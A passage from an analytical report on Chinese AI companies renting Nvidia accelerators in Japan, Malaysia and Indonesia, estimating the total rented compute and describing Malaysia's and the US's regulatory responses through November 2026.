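| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 6 months |
| Grok 4, July 2025 (estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 7 years |
| Frontier model, mid-2026 (extrapolation) | 2 × 10²⁷ | 27 years |

### Whether one rental is large enough to matter

Tan lists the small size of individual rentals among the arguments against cloud controls. He writes that INF's chips are enough to fine-tune frontier models (adjust finished models with some further training), but "orders of magnitude fewer" than INF would need to train new ones.

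This is right for the leading American models of 2026. On the figures above, INF would need about 110 times as many chips, or some 257,000 Blackwells, to finish such a run in 90 days. If the extrapolation is three times too high, INF would still need 37 times as many. Training for a full year would not help much either, since the cluster would fall short by a factor of more than 25, and few developers would want to release a model whose design was already a year old.

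But the claim understates what the cluster can do, because many training runs need far more compute than fine-tuning and far less than a frontier model. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on ten billion tokens, a generous amount, takes about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations, or 16 minutes of the cluster's time at 40 percent utilization. In 90 days, the cluster could train a new model from scratch with more than five times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which at its release was competitive with the best American models on many tests. By late 2026 such a model would be well behind the frontier, though developers learn to get more out of the same compute each year.

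The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 overstates the cluster's capacity because DeepSeek's published figures cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it. A developer that started with only INF's 2,304 chips would have to spend much of its time on those experiments, so it could not expect to produce a new model every 17 days.

The cluster could also be used to run finished models rather than train new ones. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so at 10 percent utilization, INF's chips could produce nearly eight million tokens a second from a model like DeepSeek-V3. That is far more than a start-up needs to test a financial assistant, and ample for sifting intercepted messages, a task for which Tan himself considers cloud compute sufficient. INF says it does no military work, and there is no public evidence that it does. Tom's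 Hardware reports that critics of the deal worry more about the future, because the Chinese government can compel any company to cooperate with it.

How much a single rental matters also depends on how easily others can repeat it. None of the rules that INF's deal satisfied limited the number of such deals, and Aivres was doing far more business than this. Asia Times, citing the New York Times, reports that from April 2024 to February 2026 the company's exports to Southeast Asia came to at least $5.6 billion. Computers with Blackwell chips made up more than $3 billion of that, and the servers ultimately served Chinese customers. At the price Indosat paid, $3 billion buys about 69,000 chips, or 30 clusters the size of INF's. (IANS writes that the equipment went on to China, which would be smuggling and not rental.)

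Thirty separate clusters are worse for training than one large one, because links between cities are slow. The separation hardly matters for running finished models or many medium-sized experiments. Some Chinese customers have also rented more computing power in a single deal. Tencent's deal with a Japanese provider covers 15,000 B200s and is about six and a half times the size of INF's.

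## Leases by Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, and the total they add up to

China's largest technology companies have rented far more computing power than INF Tech did, but their leases are less well documented. Journalists traced INF's racks from California to Jakarta. The evidence for leases by Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance is mostly unnamed sources, a few corporate filings, and statements that neither confirm nor deny the deals.

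### Tencent in Japan and Australia

Tencent, which runs one of China's largest clouds, reportedly rents computing power from Datasection, a Tokyo company. According to Benzinga (2025), Datasection sold marketing services until 2024, when it turned to AI infrastructure. It later announced deals for 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in data centers in Osaka and Sydney, and described the user only as "one of the world's largest cloud-service providers".

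In December 2025, Barron's named that user as Tencent. Its source was one person who learned of the connection through business dealings in Japan, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell chips reach China's Tencent via Japanese cloud service*.

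The Financial Times also named Tencent, citing several people. Wccftech's *China Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell AI chips* quotes the newspaper as saying that the contracts were worth more than $1.2 billion and covered "a significant portion" of the 15,000 chips, and that Tencent dealt with Datasection through a third party. Tan treats the deal as covering all 15,000, but the Financial Times's wording implies that this is the maximum.

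The third party is probably NauNau Japan, a Tokyo company. Datasection's financial results list it as the major customer and the source of 30.5 billion yen (roughly $200 million) of revenue in the year to March 2026, essentially everything Datasection earned from AI infrastructure, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. So Datasection itself confirms that a single very large cloud company is behind a single intermediary, and the press identified that company as Tencent.

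If Tencent did get all 15,000 chips, it agreed to pay about $80,000 for each. That works out to $1.83 per chip per hour over five years of continuous use, or $3.04 over three years. In May 2026 Datasection agreed to buy 635 servers with 5,080 of the newer B300 chips for $325 million, or about $64,000 per chip. At prices like these, a tenant pays the full price of the hardware over the contract, plus something for power, buildings and interest, without ever owning the hardware.

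### ByteDance and Alibaba in Southeast Asia

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, were training their newest models on Nvidia chips in non-Chinese-owned data centers in Singapore and Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* summarizes the report. Singaporean operators said that Chinese demand had grown since April 2025, when the US government restricted the H20, a slower chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Tighter sales controls thus seem to have pushed customers toward renting.

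ByteDance's largest known lease became public in March 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was working with Aolani Cloud on a cluster in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes 500 of the same 72-chip racks that INF used, or 36,000 Blackwells, worth about $2.5 billion. The supplier was Aivres, the California server builder in the INF deal. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

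Aolani was a young company for such a project. A group of investors that included the Singaporean firm K3 Ventures set it up in late 2023, with a holding company in the Cayman Islands, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. It had leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. Aolani told the Journal that it operated about $100 million of hardware, so the new cluster would multiply its business by 25. The plan seems to have gone ahead, since Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes a November 2026 Journal article that called ByteDance the anchor customer for roughly $2.5 billion of Aolani's hardware in Malaysia.

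On the assumptions used for INF's cluster, 36,000 Blackwells at 40 percent utilization perform about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations a day. They could match the estimated training compute of Grok 4 in a little over five months, while INF's cluster would need seven years. By August 2026, ByteDance had received about 10,000 H200s in China under the new license policy, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so the Malaysian cluster has roughly nine times the computing power of those H200s.

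ByteDance may have access to much more computing power through DayOne, a data center company with a large campus at Nusajaya in the Malaysian state of Johor. ByteDance reportedly accounts for nearly 70 percent of DayOne's business, according to Parekh's summary. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* uses satellite and drone images, company statements and the power of the cooling equipment to estimate that the campus held computing power equal to 584,000 H100s in October 2026, more than double the January figure. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the equivalent of about 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

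If one tenant could use the whole Nusajaya campus for a single job, it could finish the 2 × 10²⁷-operation frontier training run extrapolated earlier for mid-2026 in about 100 days. This weakens the argument that individual rentals are too small to matter. But Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown, and a share of DayOne's business may differ from a share of the chips on this campus. Nobody outside the companies knows whether ByteDance has most of Nusajaya or could use its part as one machine.

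Documents reviewed by Bloomberg show Alibaba using Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, a Singaporean operator that US officials are investigating over possible smuggling. According to Parekh, Alibaba also plans to use Nvidia servers at a site in Senawang, Malaysia, in which the American investment company BlackRock has a stake. No chip count or price for either arrangement has become public.

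### Ownership, contract length and unnamed customers

In every deal with known terms, the operator owns the chips. Datasection owns its B200s, and Aolani stressed to the Journal that its customers neither own its chips nor have any claim over them. Before November 2026, the operators' ownership kept these deals outside the headquarters test. Nvidia did not object to the Aolani deal, and its spokesman told the Journal that the export rules are meant to let companies build and run clouds in countries not under the controls.

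A tenant can hold most of an owner's economic position even when the operator legally owns the chips. Nvidia releases a new generation of accelerators every year or two, so the five-to-seven-year contracts that Tan reports in Southeast Asia cover most of the time a chip is worth much. The operator also depends heavily on its tenant. Nearly all of Datasection's AI revenue comes through one customer, and Aolani could hardly fill 500 racks without ByteDance.

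It is not clear who was paying for Aolani's racks. It would not be unusual for a bank to lend Aolani the money against a long contract with a company as rich as ByteDance. If ByteDance advanced the money itself, it is harder to argue that Aolani was the true recipient of the chips and ByteDance only a customer for a service.

Operators that don't name a customer usually cite confidentiality, as Datasection does. Intermediary companies make a customer harder to identify even for someone who sees the contract. Alibaba deals with Megaspeed through a Singaporean shell company owned by a Cayman Islands company that Alibaba ultimately owns, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. An operator that checked only the name on the contract would find a Singaporean customer.

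The law at the time did not require this secrecy, and companies gained little legal advantage from it. The motive was most likely political. A Chinese company that announced a $2.5 billion lease of chips it could not buy would risk prompting the US government to change the rules, and Beijing was pressing its technology companies to use Chinese chips. Tencent is also a cloud company, so it could rent some of its Japanese capacity to its own customers, but nobody has reported whether it does.

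### Kimi K3 and the August 2026 review

In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3, a model whose benchmark scores came close to those of the newest American systems. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot in a public post of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and of using the same chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. According to The Next Web, the official had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department. A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese AI companies got access to Nvidia chips abroad.

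The staff were listing countries where black markets sent restricted chips on to China, and separately, countries where Chinese companies used the chips remotely. The first list is ordinary work for an enforcement office. Remote use was generally legal, so the second makes more sense as preparation for a new rule than as a search for violations. However, the Commerce Department had already shelved several draft rules, including one that would have restricted chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

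The accusation does not support The Next Web's conclusion that Kimi K3 showed Chinese companies could still use Nvidia's best chips by entirely legal means. Renting a lawfully exported chip in Thailand was legal, but General Prohibition 10 forbids knowingly using a smuggled one. If the official was right about how Moonshot got its hardware, at least part of its supply was illegal; otherwise, Moonshot may have trained K3 on some other mixture of chips. The official did not name the Thai party, so outsiders can check little of the account.

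### The search for capacity in November 2026

By the autumn, Chinese companies were trying to rent Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington imposed new restrictions, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), which cited three unnamed people on 12 November. The companies feared that a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would hasten the restrictions.

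Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) describes plans at an early stage. One large Chinese cloud provider had discussed internally whether to lock in capacity. Some companies had asked data center operators about reservations, and smaller AI developers were considering the same in Southeast Asia. Reuters did not report a signed contract. Tencent told Reuters that its purchases and leases of computing power comply with the law, including export controls.

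The market was also tightening. Nvidia had begun to require its cloud partners to keep 51 percent of their capacity for non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). But in August the research company DC Byte had counted 31 planned data centers of at least 100 megawatts in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where only two of that size existed.

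The new BIS rule took effect a week after the Reuters report, and the market reacted immediately. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), citing CNBC, says chip sellers told neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialize in accelerators, that they would get no chips if any of their capacity went to Chinese companies. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, says operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips and banks had put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is about five times the value of the hardware in ByteDance's Aolani cluster, so even if only part of this business was Chinese, the leases journalists had found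 were a small sample of the market.

### How much China rents in total

To add up different accelerators, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed, usually at 8 bits, by that of an H100. A Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5. The unit leaves out memory, which matters a great deal when a chip runs trained models, but it works reasonably well for rented clusters because most contain H100s or Blackwells.

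These are the leases and plans for which a chip count is public:

| Tenant | Operator and place | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | 2,304 | 5,800 | Installed |
| Tencent | Datasection, Japan and Australia | Up to 15,000 | Up to 37,500 | Under contract |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | 36,000 | 90,000 | Planned |
| ByteDance | Not named, Indonesia | 7,000 | 17,500 | Under discussion |

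The leases of known size add up to at most about 151,000 H100-equivalents. Estimates of the total are four to seven times higher, so most of the estimated capacity is in clusters whose size analysts had to infer.

The most widely cited estimate is from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026), which appeared in May in The Substrate, an online publication. Cassia King works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. She looked for upper and lower bounds on the total because cloud companies do not publish it and, as far as she knows, do not report it to the US government.

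For the ceiling, she started with every accelerator that the main chip designers had sold and removed those that Chinese customers could not be renting:

| Step | H100-equivalents remaining |
|---|---|
| Chips sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 | 20 million |
| Without sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services | 16 million |
| Without the compute set aside for leading US AI developers | 11 million |
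| After sorting Nvidia's remaining customers into those that rent chips out and those that do not | 9 million |

China could reach nine million only by renting every chip on the commercial market, including those that banks, universities and American start-ups use. The inputs are also rough, since King took the sales figures from Epoch AI, which estimates them from company accounts and earnings calls. For Google's own chips alone, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and the difference between those two figures is twice King's lower bound.

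King's low estimate is 670,000 H100-equivalents, based on rentals that journalists and companies had disclosed. She thinks the true figure is probably close to that if the reports are accurate. The estimate could be too low because reporters miss deals, or too high because some of the reported clusters may be unfinished. Her high estimate is 13 times as large, and she says the main lesson of her work is how little anyone knows.

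IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a briefing for Congress, uses only the lower number. It calls this the minimum that China is reportedly using and says it could increase China's compute by at least 60 percent in 2026. An endnote bases the percentage on 670,000 H100-equivalents and cites King's article. The briefing does not independently confirm her estimate, because it cites her article and both come from the same institute.

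*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria's article for the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, uses a different method and reaches a higher estimate of 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, within a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria gave each known or suspected cluster a range of possible sizes. The range was narrow for INF, whose chip count is public, and wide for the largest single source of uncertainty, a cluster in Johor that the American company Oracle operates for ByteDance. He added ranges for Chinese tenants in American, European and other Asian data centers, based partly on tender documents, and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. His estimate is the middle result of a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly drew a value from every range and added them up.

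Zakaria's figure is about one and a half times King's. The multiplier may explain much of the difference, since King's lower bound includes only what has been reported. Both estimates depend on the same few press reports, so an error about the Johor cluster would distort both.

ChinaTalk's companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, appears at first to be independent support. Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China's AI services and training runs need and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents nationwide, including rented chips. Zakaria had reached the same total by counting chips, and the two did not compare numbers until they had finished.

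The agreement is weaker than it seems because it depends on Corvino's assumption that only 20 percent of the country's chips are working at any moment. He calculated that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, which becomes 2.8 million at that rate, but he considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible. Zakaria counts about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. Subtracting these from Corvino's total would leave almost no rented chips at 30 percent and nearly 3.8 million at 10 percent.

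Corvino also seems to allow for idle chips twice. His 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for work and training chips between runs. His own figures imply that only about 270,000 H100-equivalents are running at an average moment. If those are 20 percent of the total, China has around 1.4 million, which is fewer than Zakaria counts inside the country alone. We can therefore infer very little from the demand estimate about how much China rents.

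### What the 60 percent is a percentage of

An increase of 60 percent from 670,000 H100-equivalents implies that China otherwise has about 1.1 million. This is close to what it had bought legally or made at home by the end of 2025, judging by Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so King's base probably leaves out most smuggled chips. Zakaria's 1.8 million includes 452,000 H100-equivalents of them. The choice of base matters as much as the choice of estimate:

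| Rented compute | Added to 1.1 million | Added to 1.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| 670,000 (King) | 60% | 37% |
| 1,026,000 (ChinaTalk) | 92% | 56% |

The base could be larger still. Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, which would be about a million H100-equivalents even if all of them were H100s. On Epoch AI's middle estimate, China obtained roughly as much compute through smuggling as King thinks it rents.

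The estimates also date from the first half of 2026, and Nusajaya alone has since added some 300,000 H100-equivalents, though not necessarily all for Chinese tenants. A fair estimate for spring 2026 is that leased compute added roughly a third to nine-tenths to what China owned. Better figures would have to come from the cloud companies. Zakaria asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would tell him.

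### Which models came from rented chips

The best evidence concerns Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, which the Financial Times said the companies had trained at least partly in Southeast Asia. Tan goes a little further, writing that Alibaba and ByteDance "seem to have primarily relied" on chips there for their most advanced models. Neither company has said which versions it trained abroad, at which site or on how many chips. Qwen and Doubao are each families of models, so the reports don't show which release was trained on which cluster.

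"Trained abroad" may also describe only part of the work. Private data cannot leave China, according to Tom's Hardware, so companies have to fine-tune models on Chinese customers' data inside the country. The usual practice appears to be to train the base model on Nvidia chips abroad, copy the weights to China, do any fine-tuning on private data there, and serve Chinese users from Huawei or other domestic chips.

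Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented pool for large-scale training because of latency, the delay as data travels over a network. Latency would be a serious obstacle to a single training run spread over data centers in several countries, but it is a minor one for a run inside a single cluster in Johor, where the chips exchange data with each other and the engineers in China mainly send instructions and look at results. The reports about Qwen and Doubao are also evidence against his view.

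A strong Chinese model does not by itself show that its developer rented chips. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek trained in China on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the US restrictions, and The Information later reported that the company was also using thousands of smuggled Blackwells. For Kimi K3, there is only the White House official's accusation.

Not all rented compute goes into training, either. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China, and it intended the Aolani cluster partly for research and partly for customers worldwide, who use products such as the chatbot Dola and the video generator Dreamina. Using chips in Malaysia to run those services near their users would make sense even if ByteDance could buy all the Blackwells it wanted in China.

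## Malaysia as host: the hard-drive trip and the government's response

Outsiders mostly know about the hardware behind the big leases, including who bought it, where it is and what it cost. A case from Malaysia shows the tenant's side, and it prompted the Malaysian government to give its view of such rentals publicly.

### The trip from Beijing

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. The engineers loaded their data onto the servers to train a model, and later returned to China with the results. Huang and Lin (2025) reported the trip in the Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, which does not name the developer or the data center.

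The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* gives a total of 4.8 petabytes because it counts 80 terabytes for each drive. The Journal's wording suggests 80 terabytes in total, or about 1.3 per drive, and no hard drive on sale in 2025 could hold 80.

The Journal does not give the chip model. If each server had the usual eight accelerators, the company had 2,400 of them. If they were H100s running at 40 percent utilization, they could have repeated the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in about 40 days.

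This was the company's second visit. In July 2024 it had used the same data center through a Singaporean subsidiary. Nvidia and its vendors then began auditing the end users of their chips more strictly, and the data center asked its customer to work through a Malaysian company, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The engineers also split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at customs, after packing them all in one piece of luggage the year before.

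US export law did not require any of this. The new company was a precaution in case a supplier asked questions, and the four suitcases were a precaution in case a customs officer did.

### What it costs to move the data

The engineers chose to fly because sending so much data over the internet could take months. At a steady 100 megabits per second, 80 terabytes take:

80 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10⁸ = 6.4 million seconds ≈ 74 days

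The transfer would take about a week at one gigabit per second and 18 hours at ten. The company therefore seems to have expected no more than about 100 megabits per second across the border.

The results, including the model's parameters, came to several hundred gigabytes. Sending 500 gigabytes would take only 11 hours, even on the slow connection. A government could make it harder to bring training data in by searching every suitcase, but this would hardly delay sending a finished model out.

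Preparation took far longer than the flights. Huang and Lin report that engineers in China spent more than eight weeks optimizing the data and adjusting the training program, because they could not easily make major changes once the data had left. Mistakes after that point are expensive because the chips cost the same whether or not they are doing useful work. At $2 per chip per hour, close to the low end of what Tencent's reported contract implies, 2,400 chips cost about $115,000 a day.

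These costs fall mainly on small or occasional tenants. A company with a five-year lease can pay for a fast private line, or keep its data and some of its staff abroad. Training data that is mostly text also takes up less space than video. At roughly four bytes per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V3 take up about 60 terabytes, which would have fit on the engineers' drives.

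Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data center company GDS, described the method to Asia Times as exporting the data and importing the trained model. He has an interest in the business, since GDS owns a quarter of DayOne, the operator that reportedly depends on ByteDance for most of its revenue.

### The ministry's reply and the July 2025 permit rule

Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) responded on 18 June 2025, within a week of the Journal's report. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), an AFP story, the ministry was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. But it said servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under that law and data centers were "free to make their own commercial decisions". It also said circumventing export controls was illegal and offered to help other governments monitor trade in sensitive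 goods.

The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem?* criticized the government for having no clear means of enforcing this position. The government's data center task force worked mainly to help the industry grow and had no mandate for export controls. The criticism is fair, but acting on it would have required Malaysia to bar its data centers from business that Washington still allowed American cloud companies to do.

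On 14 July, the ministry announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance US AI chips would need a permit, as Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025) reported. The legal text, MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), is not limited to US chips, but it requires 30 days' notice only from someone who knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips will serve a "restricted activity". That term means work on weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or dealings with people engaged in such work.

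The law firm Rahmat Lim concluded in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no such suspicion did not have to notify anyone. It was unsure whether the ministry would apply the rule that way. The ministry tells exporters in its *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* to submit an assessment form for any chip that meets the technical limits, which suggests that it would not. Those limits closely follow ECCN 3A090.

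A permit application must include a reexport license from the country the chips came from. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* points out that exporters must therefore comply with foreign controls as well as Malaysian ones. A company that deliberately fails to give notice faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit, or about $5 million, which is a twentieth of what Indosat paid for INF's racks.

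The rule applies only when a chip leaves Malaysia or passes through it, so it does not cover renting chips that stay in the country, as those in the hard-drive case did. The same engineers could have made the same trip in August 2025 without notifying the ministry. The guideline lists shell companies and large transactions with newly established firms as warning signs, and the developer's Kuala Lumpur company fits that description fairly well. But the guideline is addressed to people who ship chips, not to data centers taking on tenants.

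The ministry said in July 2025 it was considering whether to add the chips to its main list of strategic goods. A year later, Malaysia notified the WTO (2026) of a licensing requirement that still treated them as "unlisted" and covered only exports.

### Export controls in the US–Malaysia trade agreement

Malaysia made a much broader promise in the trade agreement that President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed on 26 October 2025. Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" through its own regulatory process, and to ensure that its companies do not undermine those controls. Malaysia must also cooperate with a view to restricting its nationals' dealings with parties on the Entity List. In return, the United States may take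 Malaysia's cooperation into account when it administers its export controls.

The ministry played this down to Malaysians in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), which says that the article "merely" provides for cooperation on sensitive goods, subject to Malaysian law. The ministry is right about Malaysian law, but its answer omits "align", the strongest commitment in the article.

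When the two leaders signed, aligning with US controls would not have required Malaysia to restrict rental. If "in force" includes later controls, the November 2026 rule greatly expanded what Malaysia had promised.

It is uncertain whether the promise binds Malaysia. The agreement takes effect 60 days after both governments confirm completing their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date, and there is no clear public sign that they have done so. The tariffs behind it have also changed, since the US Supreme Court found Trump's global tariffs illegal, according to The Star's *Trump's new US tariff wall shakes up winners, losers lineup* (2026). In November 2026, Malaysia was still citing the deal in talks over newly proposed tariffs. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, argued that Malaysia should keep the benefit of having signed early, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised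 us 19pct'* (2026).

### How much of Johor's growth depends on Chinese tenants

Malaysia approved data center and cloud investments worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. This was 35 percent of all approved investment, according to Mustaffa (2026) in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*. Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore, has become the country's main data center hub.

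Mustaffa writes that Malaysia has 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of 23,500 megawatts. Most of that capacity probably has not been built yet. The Diplomat counted about 1,300 megawatts in operation in mid-2025 and another 3,000 under development, and Reuters describes the 117 as approved projects.

Nobody has published the Chinese share of this demand. A Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that operators may have contracted for large amounts of electricity, with half reserved for Chinese clients. He thought up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen" under the new US rule. This is one unnamed person's guess, though ByteDance's reported importance to DayOne makes it believable.

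Official investment figures show where the money comes from, but not who uses the machines. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in those nine months, with about 60 billion ringgit compared with China's 38 billion. But an American company can build for a Chinese tenant, as Oracle reportedly did for ByteDance in Johor.

Chinese customers' reasons for going to Malaysia are also mixed. Some data centers there run social media and online shops, which need fewer advanced accelerators. Doug Adams, who heads the data center business of the Japanese company NTT, told Asia Times that customers in the region increasingly prefer Singapore and its neighbors to Hong Kong. Some of this demand would remain even if Chinese companies could no longer rent Nvidia's best chips.

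In early 2025, investors already suspected that the opportunity might not last. Huang and Lin spoke to Adam Ooi, a director of a Malaysian family office, who had put $5 million into a fund that found tenants in China, Singapore and Indonesia and then bought Nvidia servers. The fund's managers had persuaded him to move fast "before the rules tighten up".

### What only a host government can do

BIS can refuse a license, fine a company or put it on the Entity List, but it cannot send officers into a data center in Johor without Malaysia's consent or order a Malaysian operator to hand over its records. To inspect a site or see its records, BIS needs help from the host government or from an operator that cooperates to protect its supply of chips.

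The hard-drive trip shows some of what a host country could find out. Malaysian customs officers could have inspected the drives. The company registry already listed the Kuala Lumpur company's directors and its offshore parent, which is how the Journal found them, but the records led no further. Malaysian officials could have counted the servers and, with suitable legal powers, demanded the rental contract, the payment records and the logs showing who used them.

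A government that licenses data centers can ask for such information in advance and shut down an operator that refuses. The Diplomat suggested requiring operators to verify their clients' identities, record where training data comes from and report sensitive uses. Verifying identities is the most practical of these, because an operator can ask for proof of ownership but would mostly have to trust what a client says is on 60 hard drives.

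On 12 November 2026, Johari said Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips. Anyone planning a data center would have to disclose who would run it, where it would be and how many accelerators it would bring in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), another Reuters story. Inspectors could compare that number with the chips on site to find out whether any were missing, but they could not tell from the count who was renting the rest. Johari's stated concern was reexport. Asked about Speedmatrix, a local unit of the Singaporean operator Megaspeed, he said that if a company bought accelerators for its own data centers, he could not see what law he would use to investigate it.

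Singapore takes a similar view. Its authorities say they are not legally obliged to enforce other countries' export controls, but will not condone companies that use a connection with Singapore to avoid them. In early 2025 they charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying about where Nvidia servers would end up. An openly agreed rental would not support such a charge, because fraud depends on a lie. In Indonesia, the clearest public position on INF's racks came from Indosat's chief executive, not the government.

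A host country that scrutinizes its tenants more closely risks losing them to a less strict neighbor, and it may also annoy Beijing. After the Journal's report, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China opposed "coercing other countries to restrict their cooperation with China". The remark was aimed at Washington but presumably meant for Kuala Lumpur as well.

Malaysia also had much to lose by defying Washington. It exported goods worth 199 billion ringgit to the United States in 2024, including 56 billion ringgit of semiconductors, according to the ministry's answers on the trade agreement. Its data centers also depend on American chips. Once BIS had restricted remote access, Malaysia risked losing that supply if it accepted every Chinese tenant.

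### Malaysia's response in November 2026

Investors reacted before the government did to the new US rule, which requires licenses for certain chip shipments to five countries and for some remote access. On 17 November, shares in MN Holdings fell by as much as 19 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not pulled out, and that projects with many Chinese customers might struggle to find funding.

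A day later, Johari said data centers should comply with the US rule. He said it gave investors "clear direction", but he wanted Washington to explain how it applied to licensing and to services for third parties, which would include rentals. The government would inform all 117 approved projects once it knew the requirements. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) also reports that Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local unit, six days after Johari had said there were no plans to do so. He still had no evidence that any tenant had reexported chips.

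The United States then put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. On 24 November, MITI told data centers through Malaysia's investment authority not to host these seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. (Mustaffa counts three as Malaysian, while Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms* counts two.) Seventeen months earlier, the ministry had said that data centers could make their own commercial decisions.

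The advice covered seven named companies, and Malaysia still had no general rule on who may rent a chip. It affected at least one large customer, Alibaba. The New York Times had reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian company YTL (Tan Ai Leng, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Alibaba was not one of the seven, so the advice did not stop it from looking for another operator.

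## Megaspeed and the checks Nvidia makes on its cloud customers

Renting out chips abroad was legal only if the operator kept them. US officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly served Alibaba, helped get restricted Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no criminal charges have been made public. The case also raises the question of how much Nvidia knew about a company that had bought billions of dollars of its hardware.

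### Who owns Megaspeed and what it bought

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to the Reuters story *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (AsiaOne, 2026). Its business filings name another Singaporean company, Swiftdata, as its sole owner. The same two Singaporean citizens are the only listed officers of both companies.

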